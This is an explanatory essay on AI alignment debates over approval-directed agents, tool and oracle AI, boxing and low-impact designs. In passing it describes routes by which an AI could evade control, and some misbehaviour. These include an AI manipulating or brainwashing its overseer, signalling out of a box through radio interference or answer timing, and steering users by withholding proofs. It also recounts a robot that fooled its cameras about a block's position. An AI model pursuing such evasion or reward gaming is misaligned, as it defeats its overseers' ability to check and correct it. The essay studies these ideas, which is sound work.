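# The safe-but-insufficient dilemma for AI agents limited to approved actions

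## What it means to limit an AI to approved actions

An approval-bounded agent is an AI system that acts only in ways its overseer approves of. The overseer is a person, possibly assisted by AI systems, who doesn't need to watch every step because the agent can learn to predict what the overseer would approve of and act on those predictions. This approach appeals to people who worry about AI systems pursuing their own goals, since few overseers would approve of deception or sabotage. Researchers have long disputed whether such an agent could also accomplish enough. Critics argue that approval keeps an agent safe only while it is fairly weak, and that the most important use for a powerful AI, stopping an uncontrolled AI from causing a catastrophe, requires a strong one.

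The best-known critics work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It soon turned to the problem of aligning such an AI with human values, and it now calls for a stop to AI development until someone has solved that problem. Yudkowsky is its leading writer, and the blog posts he wrote from 2006 on led to the online community LessWrong. Paul Christiano is on the other side of the debate. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He joined the foundation's board in September 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026).

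### Choosing by predicted approval

Christiano described the idea in December 2014, in an essay now available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. (Arbital was a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment.) In the essay, a human named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. For each available action a, Arthur estimates r(a), the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[r(a)]. Because Hugh does not actually rate most actions, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the Hugh whom Arthur imagines can deliberate far longer than the real one could.

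Suppose someone asks an AI to sell a used car with a worn gearbox. A goal-directed agent told to get the best price chooses the listing it predicts will bring in the most money. If hiding the gearbox problem adds $600 to the expected price, the agent hides it, unless whoever wrote the goal thought to forbid that. An approval-directed agent chooses the listing it predicts the owner would rate highest on reflection. An honest owner would give a lower rating to a listing that hid the problem, so the agent discloses it. A dishonest owner's agent would hide it, because approval protects the overseer and not necessarily anyone else. The drawback is that the agent will not advertise the car in an odd way that would bring in another $600 if the owner could not see why, even after an afternoon's thought.

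How to program this depends on what the AI can already do. In the easy case, Christiano imagined a system that assigns probabilities to ordinary sentences. The programmer uses it to predict how Hugh would rate each available action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide on the rating, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In a harder case, the agent has only examples to learn from. Hugh occasionally rates an action, the agent fits a model to those ratings, and at each step it takes the action the model predicts Hugh would rate highest. In 2014 Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high, but he later came to think it was the closest to how developers would really build AI systems.

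Approval-directed agents are one type of what Christiano named act-based agents. On Arbital's page about act-based agents, he also includes imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All three work from the user's short-term preferences about the next act and don't need a complete account of what the user wants from the future.

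### What approval should guarantee, and on what conditions

An agent that follows the rule perfectly never takes an action its overseer would reject on reflection, provided it always has an acceptable option, such as asking the overseer. Nearly any overseer would reject the agent lying to them, preventing them from shutting it down, or secretly gathering power. The rule should therefore exclude deception and takeover without a separate prohibition for each.

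An approval-directed agent judges a plan by whether the human, as he is now, approves of it, not by the ratings it will lead to. Steven Byrnes (2026) draws this distinction in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, using earlier work by Abram Demski. An agent that plans to maximize its future ratings has a reason to brainwash the person who gives them, because a brainwashed person will rate anything highly. With an approval-directed agent, the plan "brainwash the human" scores badly because the human disapproves of it now.

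Christiano also expected small mistakes to do little harm. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would be lackadaisical, and Hugh would notice. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would instead have a motive to hide the error. Even an agent with a very vague understanding of people could guess that they do not approve of it killing them. In the Arbital discussion, Ryan Carey objected that this reasoning suits an agent that picks actions roughly as a human would, but that an agent searching hard for the top-rated action may find a strange one where its model of approval is wrong. The objection seems right for such an agent, because choosing the highest-rated action favors actions the model overrates, and a wider search finds more of them.

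The guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, the agent estimates approval accurately. Byrnes points out that a person in daily life considers several plans a second, so an AI doing many years' worth of work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human can supply that many, so a learned substitute has to, and the guarantee holds only where its evaluations match the real overseer's.

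Accurate predictions can still mislead an agent if the overseer chooses ratings badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur, the agent, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano advises that Hugh lower the rating for taking the risk itself and penalize needless caution only slightly. If Hugh rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, for example, turning back has the higher expected rating.

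The overseer also has to understand the action. If he rejects everything he cannot follow, he stays safe but loses the benefit of every good idea beyond his understanding. He could gain some of that benefit by approving ideas that merely look good, but then his approval would no longer rule out harmful ones. Christiano took the cautious approach for act-based agents, which do not take an action if humans cannot see how it serves their goals.

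Finally, the agent must have no internal part that works against the overseer. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and the part of him that does the predicting might itself pursue goals. Christiano proposed applying approval to the inner steps as well, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly. He argued that such an agent would not exploit a mistake in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh would not approve of the reasoning behind the exploit. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects the remaining doubts. Maximizing approval is still maximizing something, and the best way to predict an overseer may be to create goal-seeking processes inside the agent that eventually overpower the outer layer.

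Christiano called the question of inner goals probably the most important one to follow up. He acknowledged that if developers search blindly for an agent and keep the candidate that scores best on reported approval, that agent might not seek approval in other situations. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but humans do not reliably pursue it. In 2014 Christiano concluded that such a search probably could not produce approval-directed agents. He later abandoned that conclusion and made the problem his main research priority.

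### An overseer who can judge only some proposals

Even with all the conditions in place, an approval-directed agent does only what looks good both to it and to its overseer. Christiano, who called the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh, wrote that "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability" limits the agent's decisions. He did not think this was fatal, because the imagined Hugh may have more time than the real one, along with computers, assistants and hindsight. Hugh may also judge smaller decisions. If he rates chess moves, Arthur can play no better than Hugh would with long thought. If he rates each choice about which line of play to explore next, the resulting system may play much better than he does.

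A hypothetical example shows where the limit matters. A town wants to reduce flooding, an AI agent proposes plans, and the town's engineer is the overseer. Points represent each plan's actual value.

| Plan | Worth | Can the engineer judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the drains | 2 | Yes |
| Raise the embankment | 5 | Yes |
| Divert the water into the next village | −10 | Yes |
| Pump schedule A, from a model she cannot follow | 20 | No |
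| Pump schedule B, from the same model | −100 | No |

If she rejects every plan she cannot judge, the agent raises the embankment and the town gets 5 points. A cleverer agent would not help, because she would reject its new ideas along with the pump schedules. If she approves plans that merely look promising, she would approve either pump schedule, because A and B look the same to her. An agent that chose between them by coin toss would get the town −40 points on average, and one with a hidden aim that B served would choose B every time. If the town needs 15 points to get through the winter, the only plan that would provide them is one she cannot vouch for.

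### The dilemma in terms of G and T

The general argument uses capability instead of points. The guarantee limit, G, is the highest capability at which approval still gives good reason to think an agent is safe. The task threshold, T, is the lowest capability that suffices for the transformative work in question, which for Yudkowsky and his colleagues is whatever would end the danger from unaligned AI. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (2022), warned researchers against replacing this hard problem with the far easier one of building a "safe-but-useless AI".

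1. Approval gives good reason to think an agent safe only if the agent's capability is at most G.
2. An agent can do the needed work only if its capability is at least T.
3. G is lower than T.
4. Therefore no agent can do the needed work while approval gives good reason to think it safe.

An agent whose capability falls between G and T meets neither requirement. The logic is sound, but the first two premises do little more than restate the definitions, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that G lies below T. The conclusion does not rule out that an agent above G is in fact safe, or that people have some other reason to trust it.

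Yudkowsky's case for the third premise rests mostly on T being high. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a "safe-but-useless" tradeoff, using a sponge as the example. A sponge is perfectly safe, but it can't stop a less scrupulous company from building a dangerous AI six months later. Preventing that takes what he calls a pivotal act, a feat that decisively improves humanity's prospects, and he holds that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform one. Arbital's *Safe but useless* states the general charge that this kind of safety implies uselessness and that any AI powerful enough to be useful will still be unsafe.

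The argument so far is general, so applying it to approval-bounded agents requires a reason to expect G to be low. The engineer's reason is that as an agent grows more capable and its overseer does not, the overseer can judge a smaller share of the agent's best ideas. Christiano accepted this much. He wrote that users would have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, or at least "within striking distance", as when a person needs days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds.

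He concluded that overseers should become more capable too. This would raise G, which is the most direct way to resist the dilemma. In the town's case, the engineer would get assistants able to break the pump model into pieces she can check. Amplification, Christiano's method for doing this on a large scale, combines an overseer with many copies of an AI assistant whose work the overseer already approves. Byrnes doubts that it would ever yield very powerful systems. His example is an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and would next try an idea whose terms neither its overseer nor any learned imitation of the overseer understands.

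Others try to lower T. The town might reach 15 points with three more embankments. Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), argues that talk of single pivotal acts is misleading, because many modest improvements by different people and AI systems could add up to the same result. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but not yet able to disempower humanity. People are protected there because the AI, given the precautions around it, lacks the opportunity to take over, so the idea does not depend on approval. Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists or would last long.

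One can also deny that safety and usefulness lie on one scale. The engineer's trouble with schedule B comes from what the agent might want and what she can check. Under the premises, capability is a single number, and an agent can no longer be trusted once that number is high enough. Yet an agent clever enough to find B does no harm if it doesn't want to propose it. Byrnes uses human pride as a model for such an agent. A man who admires an honest friend and takes pride in his own honesty will often refuse to trick that friend, even when he is certain he could get away with it. He imagines the friend's disapproval, and this can stop him even if the friend is less clever than he is. Byrnes says he does not know how to turn this into a safe AI.

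A different version separates skills, so that an agent might be far better than people at engineering but remain poor at manipulating them. Yudkowsky thinks such separations fail for the problems that matter. He argues that the methods that best solve hard problems also work on problems nobody wanted solved, just as any system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

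## 2012 to 2016: The objection that a safe AI would be useless

Yudkowsky made the "safe but useless" objection to AIs that would only answer questions before anyone made it to AIs limited to approved actions. The same argument applies, with small changes, to AIs in sealed computers, AIs that avoid large effects on the world and AIs built for small tasks.

### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In one part, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings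 and get another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone.

Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same to be true of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as versatile as a person. Such a tool might help its users work out how to build a safe agent. He conceded that someone might build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, but thought a person so reckless would ignore safety theory too.

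Yudkowsky had already discussed question-answering AIs in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), where he argued that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, and Yudkowsky's 2012 reply was more specific. It argued that users can't check many of the plans that a very capable tool would recommend. If the tool tells them that a certain DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, they can't confirm how the protein will fold. Requiring the tool to explain itself doesn't help much, because it then needs a rule for choosing explanations. A rule that rewards accurate predictions could favor telling a patient that he will soon die, if the news would cause a despair that kills him, and one that rewards good outcomes could favor telling him something false. Yudkowsky claimed that tool AI was less safe than it sounded, and that building one would take the same specialists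 as building a safe agent. He didn't claim that it was useless, or even that it was the wrong choice.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would be less useful than agents, partly because human oversight limits their speed. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, the system can never run more than twice as fast, however good its algorithm becomes. People also eventually make the results worse. In chess games between teams that each combined humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 teams increasingly won because a human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes a misclick.

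Branwen also argued that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a machine part fails, and the answer could be anywhere in a range of 1,000 degrees. To find it to within one degree, the program needs about a thousand tests if it picks temperatures at random, but about ten if it picks each test to halve the remaining range. In general, choosing samples this way can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). He also gave what he called a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose not to act, so it can match any tool and do better wherever acting helps.

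The argument about speed hurts Karnofsky's proposal more than the argument about learning does. Much of what Branwen counts as action takes place inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or how long to keep calculating. A tool could do all of that and still finish by displaying a list. But a person has to read the list, and this costs time that a competitor's agent doesn't spend. On this point events have favored Branwen. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects announcements from OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google, all promoting agents in 2025, in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*

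In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. He reasoned that the AI is often the most effective resource its users have, so the best plan for almost any goal is to make the AI an agent with that goal. One commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is true, but Google Maps searches only among roads, so it can't recommend that the driver give it control of the car, or suggest a way to protect the world from dangerous AI. A tool that could search for ways to protect the world might well also find the plan of turning itself into an agent.

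### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Oracle* defines an oracle as an AI designed only to answer questions. Yudkowsky put his case against oracles into a dialogue, Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, in which Alice proposes one and Bob looks for ways it could go wrong. Bob first points out that the AI will stick to answering questions only if its makers get its goals right, which is the difficult part of making any AI safe. The restriction also gives up the protection from other AIs that an AI able to act in the world might provide. He says an oracle only 0.01% safer than an AI that acts wouldn't be worth building. Users could ask an oracle for the code of an AI that acts, but an oracle used that way would be no easier to build safely.

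Alice stops relying on the AI's goals and instead limits how it can affect the world. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link. Bob replies that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves, and that nobody can foresee every trick that something far smarter could use. Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers. She proposes not telling it that humans exist, but it may deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits, but it could send a message through their timing, so she fixes the timing.

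By then Bob doubts that anyone could do anything interesting with the few remaining bits. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that an AI with the wrong goals could choose the policy that helps a hostile AI arise later, and that the two AIs could coordinate even before the later one exists.

Alice then limits the AI to answers that people don't have to take on trust. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI may send a proof of it to a checking program. The proof must follow from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics. The checker outputs a 1 or a 0, and thermite then destroys the checker. The AI can withhold a proof, but it can't make a false proof pass. Bob agrees that this system might work, but says it is now useless.

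In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice protests that they could ask about the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that the box could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but he thinks it would put MIRI's own research ahead by only a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the right theorems. When Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, Bob objects that an AI that proposes the outline of a new AI design, along with something proved about it, again has a wide channel for influencing the world.

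A series of one-bit answers can convey a lot of information. A commenter on Arbital compared the box to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some setting of yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions. Suppose engineers want a design that consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. They ask whether an acceptable design exists with the first choice set to yes, and if they get no proof, they ask about no. By repeating this for each choice, they can get a complete design after at most 40 questions. The AI can't influence which design they get if only one is acceptable, but if thousands are, it can steer them to the one it prefers by withholding proofs that would lead to the others.

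### The scissors, and four kinds of restriction

The name "safe but useless" comes from an Arbital entry that Yudkowsky last edited in June 2016, which compares such an AI to a pair of scissors. Safety scissors are just sharp enough to cut paper, and someone determined could still hurt a person with them. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber stops them from cutting paper. They might still cut clay, but Yudkowsky replies that this helps only if someone can name a really valuable job for a clay cutter. His example of scissors that cut only clay is the provability oracle. He suggests a rock as a mathematical model of perfect safety without usefulness.

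The argument has the same form for every design. A restriction makes the AI safe by removing something it could use to do harm, but the AI needs the same thing to do the work people want.

| Design | What the restriction removes | The use that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Acting in the world | Fast action, and action that people can't carry out themselves |
| Boxed AI | Nearly all output | Inventions, plans and designs |
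| Low-impact agent | Large effects | Large changes that people want |
| Task-limited AI | Broad abilities and resources | Work that draws on many abilities |

The low-impact agent fits the pattern best. It tries to avoid large side effects, so that nobody has to teach it which effects are bad. Arbital's *Low impact* gives one definition, which penalizes a plan in proportion to E[d(x, y)], the expected distance between x, the outcome if the agent does nothing, and y, the outcome if it carries out the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this distance is 5 for painting a town's cars pink, 800 for releasing a plague, and 1,000 for stopping every dangerous AI project. Any limit on impact that rules out the plague also rules out stopping the AI projects.

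Yudkowsky considered exempting the consequences of completing the task. But then the agent could paint the cars with self-replicating pink machines, and whatever the machines did afterwards would be exempt too. To allow only the consequences people want, the agent must be able to tell good effects from bad ones, and low impact was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Christiano suggested letting the agent learn which changes people would object to. He argued that an agent that can recognize a big change can at least learn how often big changes turn out to matter. Yudkowsky's reply, in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Low impact*, concerned how much checking people can do. Suppose ten people can each do 4 careful checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the agent ranks the catastrophic change 1,000th on its list of changes to check, nobody looks at it. This is a real difficulty,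 but it depends on how well the agent ranks the changes, which better training could improve.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful about task-limited AI. An AI for a modest job may need only modest powers, and never running a dangerous search is safer than running it and counting on a harmless result. But in *Limited AGI* (2017), he wrote that limiting an AGI is difficult because it doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes. Both abilities come from the same general machinery, so its makers can't simply reduce one without affecting the other.

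### When the charge holds

The argument works only if danger and usefulness come from the same property, and danger begins at a lower level of it than usefulness does. In the terms of the dilemma, G has to be below T.

Scissors are an awkward example, because children's scissors partly solve the problem. They usually have rounded tips, which removes much of the danger without affecting the edges that do the cutting. The analogy seems to show a necessary tradeoff because it varies only the sharpness of the blades.

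With oracles, the property in question is how much the AI can tell people, but the danger comes from information that people act on without being able to check it. A verified proof is safe to believe however long it is, and a thousand proofs are worth more than one. The box could also do more than Bob allows. Programmers could write programs designed never to reveal a password and have the box confirm that each one never does, because that is a mathematical statement. This would make computers harder for a hostile AI to break into. It wouldn't end the danger from AI, but it would be more useful than cutting clay. Inventions are harder to check, because a machine can pass every test its buyers think of and still do something they didn't test for.

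The word "useless" is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky has to mean useless for a pivotal act, because Google Maps is limited and fairly safe, and many people find it useful every day. Hospitals are also useless by that standard, so the objection shows only that no single limited AI would be enough. It leaves open whether many of them together might be. Bob dismisses that idea as "contributing one more thingy to a big pool" without arguing against it. Yudkowsky's own lesson from the dialogue is more modest. He says that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should explain exactly how they would use it to save the world, because the details often reveal that the plan is unsafe or accomplishes little. That is good advice even if some such plans would work.

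Steven Byrnes offered a plan of this kind in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). If an oracle is too weak for the work, he wrote, people can ask it how to build a stronger one and make the changes themselves, or ask it how to design a safe agent. He also used Branwen's point about competition to argue for oracles. However capable safe AIs become, he argued, someone will be tempted to try a stronger and less safe design, so people will eventually have to agree on a limit. A rule that an AGI may only put pixels on a screen would be easier for outside inspectors to verify than a rule about how much impact is too much.

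Alice had proposed nearly the same thing when she wanted the AI to suggest theorems, and Bob refused because he assumed the AI was hostile. Byrnes instead assumed that researchers had already built an oracle that answers honestly. His plan is reasonable under that assumption, but if the oracle were hostile, each generation could plant something in the next. One commenter replied that building an oracle that isn't secretly an agent seems as hard as the rest of the problem. Byrnes answered that he only meant to show that oracles are worth the effort. He had marked the post as low-confidence from the start, and in 2022 he added a note that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

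Yudkowsky and Soares raised the objection again in 2025, in the online materials for their book. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they write that anyone can make an AI safe by burying its computers under a dozen meters of concrete, but that it then can't cure cancer. Their new Alice is the only person the AI may talk to. To build miraculous technology on its instructions, she will have to do many things she doesn't understand, which makes her the AI's arms and legs. Yudkowsky once won $20 by playing a boxed AI in a private chat and persuading his human gatekeeper to let him out. The argument about Alice doesn't require her to be so persuadable, because she is dangerous even if she only does her job of carrying out the AI's instructions.

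They add that the question is outdated, since AI companies now connect their systems to the internet and let them run code. This describes the companies fairly, but it has no bearing on whether a more careful developer could get useful work out of a restricted AI.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might in principle build an AI that wanted good outcomes and so wouldn't need to be confined. An approval-directed agent is supposed to be closer to this than to a confined AI, because it looks for actions its overseer would endorse and has no other aim to restrain. The objection can still apply to its overseer. If she approves only what she understands, she never carries out plans she doesn't understand on the AI's behalf, but she also never builds the technology that would have required her to.

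## 2015 to 2016: The first exchange over predicted approval

An AI that has to wait for a person's approval is slow, as Branwen argued about tool AIs. Christiano's remedy was to have the AI predict what the person would say and ask only occasionally. In the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, he and Yudkowsky debated whether this would be safe. The page is about AIs that carry out limited orders and leave long-term planning to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an AI a genie, and one that pursues long-term goals by its own judgment a sovereign. A genie can ask its users questions along the way. According to the page, aiming for a genie might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

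The debate was under way by 31 December 2015, when Yudkowsky (2015) answered Christiano's two main claims. It resumed after *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) listed problems that Yudkowsky thought researchers could start on. He posted the list on 15 March and last edited it on 14 April. In one comment, Christiano quotes a sentence that is missing from the edited version, so he probably wrote the comment between those dates.

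### Asking a predicted overseer

Christiano explained the method in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital. Whenever the AI needs a person's judgment, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, the AI asks the person, who can take hours to answer. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if asked and immediately acts on that prediction.

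An AI that made a million decisions a day would ask about ten times. If each answer took half an hour, the person would work five hours a day. Answering a question about every decision would take 500,000 hours a day. Christiano argued that the chance of heads should stay above zero because the person needs practice and the AI needs examples. An AI that understands people well may need very few examples. Anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to a plan to drop them.

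In the debate, Christiano applied this method to genies. He started with any genie that behaves safely when it consults people. His modified version, which he called a pseudo-genie, nearly always uses a prediction where the original would ask a person or give them a chance to intervene.

Christiano wanted this because he expected people to need advice from AI systems on difficult decisions, and expected those systems to need to consult people too. Suppose a person asks five AI advisers, and each adviser has to ask another person, who asks five more advisers. With four layers of advisers, a single decision requires 781 people. With eight layers, it requires 488,281. If each adviser asks a real person only with probability p, the expected number of people grows from one layer to the next only if 5p is greater than 1. If p is 0.001%, the chain almost always stops with the first person. Christiano's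 plan to build ever stronger overseers out of AI assistants depended on some way of consulting far fewer people.

### When the pseudo-genie fails

Christiano's weak claim is that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it predicts a person inaccurately or if the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. His strong claim is that, as long as the person behaves sensibly, an inaccurate prediction causes a catastrophe only if it is obviously and badly wrong. The strong claim matters more in practice because no predictor is always accurate, but a good one might avoid such blunders. Christiano set aside one exception, in which the AI believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person, and so predicts bizarre answers.

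Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, with some conditions. One was that people have to answer as they would have if they had been involved all along. If the AI predicts a user's answers to 99 questions and then asks the user the hundredth, the user has no memory of answering the first 99 and may judge the hundredth differently as a result.

He also doubted that most genies worth building could predict people reliably "at all the most critical junctures". He thought a genie might safely make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. When Christiano wrote that a genie's only advantage seemed to be that it made no prediction errors about humans, Yudkowsky answered, "Well, YES." Arbital lists a type of genie whose makers forbid it to model human minds in much detail. Converting it into a pseudo-genie would remove the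 restriction that was supposed to make it safe. In the comment Yudkowsky was answering, Christiano also wrote that he saw little hope of an AI following an instruction such as "do no harm" without predicting what its user would count as harm.

Today's language models can usually tell what an ordinary person would object to, which supports Christiano on everyday cases. Yudkowsky's doubts were about rare cases. To argue against the strong claim, he imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, and the AI predicts "red" again. The person finds this ridiculous, but it was a reasonable guess from the AI's evidence.

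Random consultation would almost never prevent this mistake, because the chance of asking about any particular barrel is 1 in 100,000. The AI could instead ask whenever it was unsure. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for such cases, gives a 1 in 11 chance that the barrel after nine red ones is different, which is enough to make a careful AI ask. After 9,998 red barrels, the chance is only 1 in 10,000. Yudkowsky meant the hidden contents to represent parts of human values and reasoning that past answers don't reveal, and he saw such cases as the reason to keep involving real people.

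### A remark made in 1 of 100 rounds

Yudkowsky worried more about small errors that add up. He imagined an important remark that a person would make in at least 1 of 100 rounds of commands. The best guess for any single round is that the person won't make it, but guessing that every time would leave the remark out of all 100 rounds, which would be catastrophic.

Suppose an AI manages a reservoir and proposes each day how much water to release. Its proposals are slightly too high, so the reservoir loses 0.2% of its capacity a day. On 99% of days, the manager approves the release without comment. On the other 1%, she asks how full the reservoir is and corrects the error. A pseudo-genie that always uses her most likely reply predicts her correctly 99% of the time, but it never predicts her question, so the error goes uncorrected and the reservoir is empty after 500 days. If the real manager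 has an independent 1% chance of asking each day, the chance that she never asks in 500 days is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice that the remark was overdue. Whether that reply is right depends on how the rounds are related. The table compares a person who makes the remark exactly once in 100 rounds, at a random point, with one who has the same chance of making it in every round, however many there are. Each figure is the chance that the person makes the remark in that round if they haven't made it yet.

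| Round | Exactly one remark in 100 rounds | Same chance every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 51 | 2% | 1% |
| 91 | 10% | 1% |
| 99 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% |

A predictor that counts rounds will predict the remark by the final round, if there is one, although the remark may come too late to help. If the remark has the same chance of occurring in every round, silence always remains the best guess. Yudkowsky described a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds, with no final round.

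The reservoir runs dry because the AI always acts on the most likely reply. It could instead choose replies at random according to their probabilities, so that the predicted manager asks her question about one day in 100. That would make the reservoir about as safe as it is under the real manager. Yudkowsky's 2016 list of open problems includes imitation that accounts for these probabilities. But random choice doesn't help when the timing matters and the AI can't see what prompts the remark. For example, if the manager would shout "stop" on seeing a crack in the dam, a "stop" predicted on a random day is unlikely to come in time to protect people downstream.

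Christiano also suggested training an AI to flag any instruction that had a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection. He thought this would catch most of the instructions people would object to. At the reservoir, this AI would either miss the daily error or flag every release. If it flagged every release, the manager would again have to answer every day.

### Approval given by mistake

A person might also approve a plan that kills him, and the AI might predict this correctly. Yudkowsky expected an approval-directed agent to seek out such plans, because it searches for whatever the person will approve. He predicted that when he pointed out such a plan, Christiano would add a feature to exclude it, and that they would go back and forth like this for a while. He expected that if Christiano ever specified a design completely, he would conclude that it would kill its operator, and Christiano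 would disagree for reasons that weren't purely mathematical.

This objection doesn't refute the weak claim, which makes an exception for failures the original genie would also have had. But predicted approval can make the fatal plans much easier to find. Suppose one plan in a million is fatal and would still win approval. A genie that shows a person ten plans a day would take about 270 years, on average, to come across one. An agent that tests a thousand plans a second against its prediction of the person's response would take about 17 minutes. Yudkowsky had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote the weak claim to require that the conversion not introduce new ways of optimizing for the user's response.

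Christiano's pseudo-genie is less exposed to this than an approval-directed agent. It predicts an instruction and then carries it out, so it doesn't have to compare plans by how much the person would like them. Christiano said optimizing plans to avoid looking objectionable "should never ever happen", and he acknowledged that using approval instead of imitation might raise further concerns.

He gave a real example himself in the 2016 discussion on Arbital. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn had told him about a robot that learned to recognize success at a task, which he thought was putting a block into a slot, and then learned to produce whatever it would recognize as success. It held the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. He thought the researchers had fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions. People could easily see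 that this block was in the wrong place, but Yudkowsky worried about cases where they couldn't see the problem, such as an AI that learns how people identify burritos and then makes a weird object that looks to them exactly like one.

Christiano answered by defining a burrito as whatever a good judge, given enough time, would call a burrito. An AI could then learn which objects were definitely burritos and make those. He admitted that producing a good enough judge would require solving several big research problems, but he thought people could largely leave avoiding mistakes to the learning system.

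### Whether errors lead to alien goals

Christiano agreed that AIs would mispredict people, but he wrote that "the resulting failures don't look malignant." He and Yudkowsky both feared an AI that skillfully pursued alien goals. An AI that merely misunderstood its user would do something the user didn't quite want, but Christiano expected this to be temporary and no worse than its other mistakes. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that a pseudo-genie would predict him giving instructions that led to his own death, and Yudkowsky said yes.

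Christiano described Yudkowsky's reasoning in a comment on Arbital's page about act-based agents. An AI might conclude from people's behavior that they approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, but get the quantity slightly wrong. In an unusual situation, maximizing it might mean killing them, and the AI would predict that they approve. Christiano objected that this prediction is comically bad to a human, so the question is how hard it would be for an AI to notice that it is bad or at least uncertain.

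If the AI's mistakes are unrelated, they push its behavior in different directions, and people can correct them one at a time. Mistakes that all come from the same wrong rule push it in one direction, much as a wrong goal would. The AI would also use that rule to predict people's objections, so it wouldn't expect anyone to object to those mistakes. With a 0.001% chance of consultation, a real person would review an average of one decision in 100,000. Christiano had recognized the danger when he proposed to study the method with a $50,000 grant. In his summary on the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) page, he wrote that the approach is safe only if researchers ensure that incorrect predictions of the human operator do no harm.

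Christiano thought experiments could settle how hard such things are to learn, and he pointed out that programs that learn have generally done better than those with rules written by hand. On Arbital, Yudkowsky replied that the experiments might not settle it in time, because Christiano could respond to failures in simple systems by saying that more powerful ones would predict better, while Yudkowsky himself could respond to successes by saying that the tests were too much like the training. Yudkowsky didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

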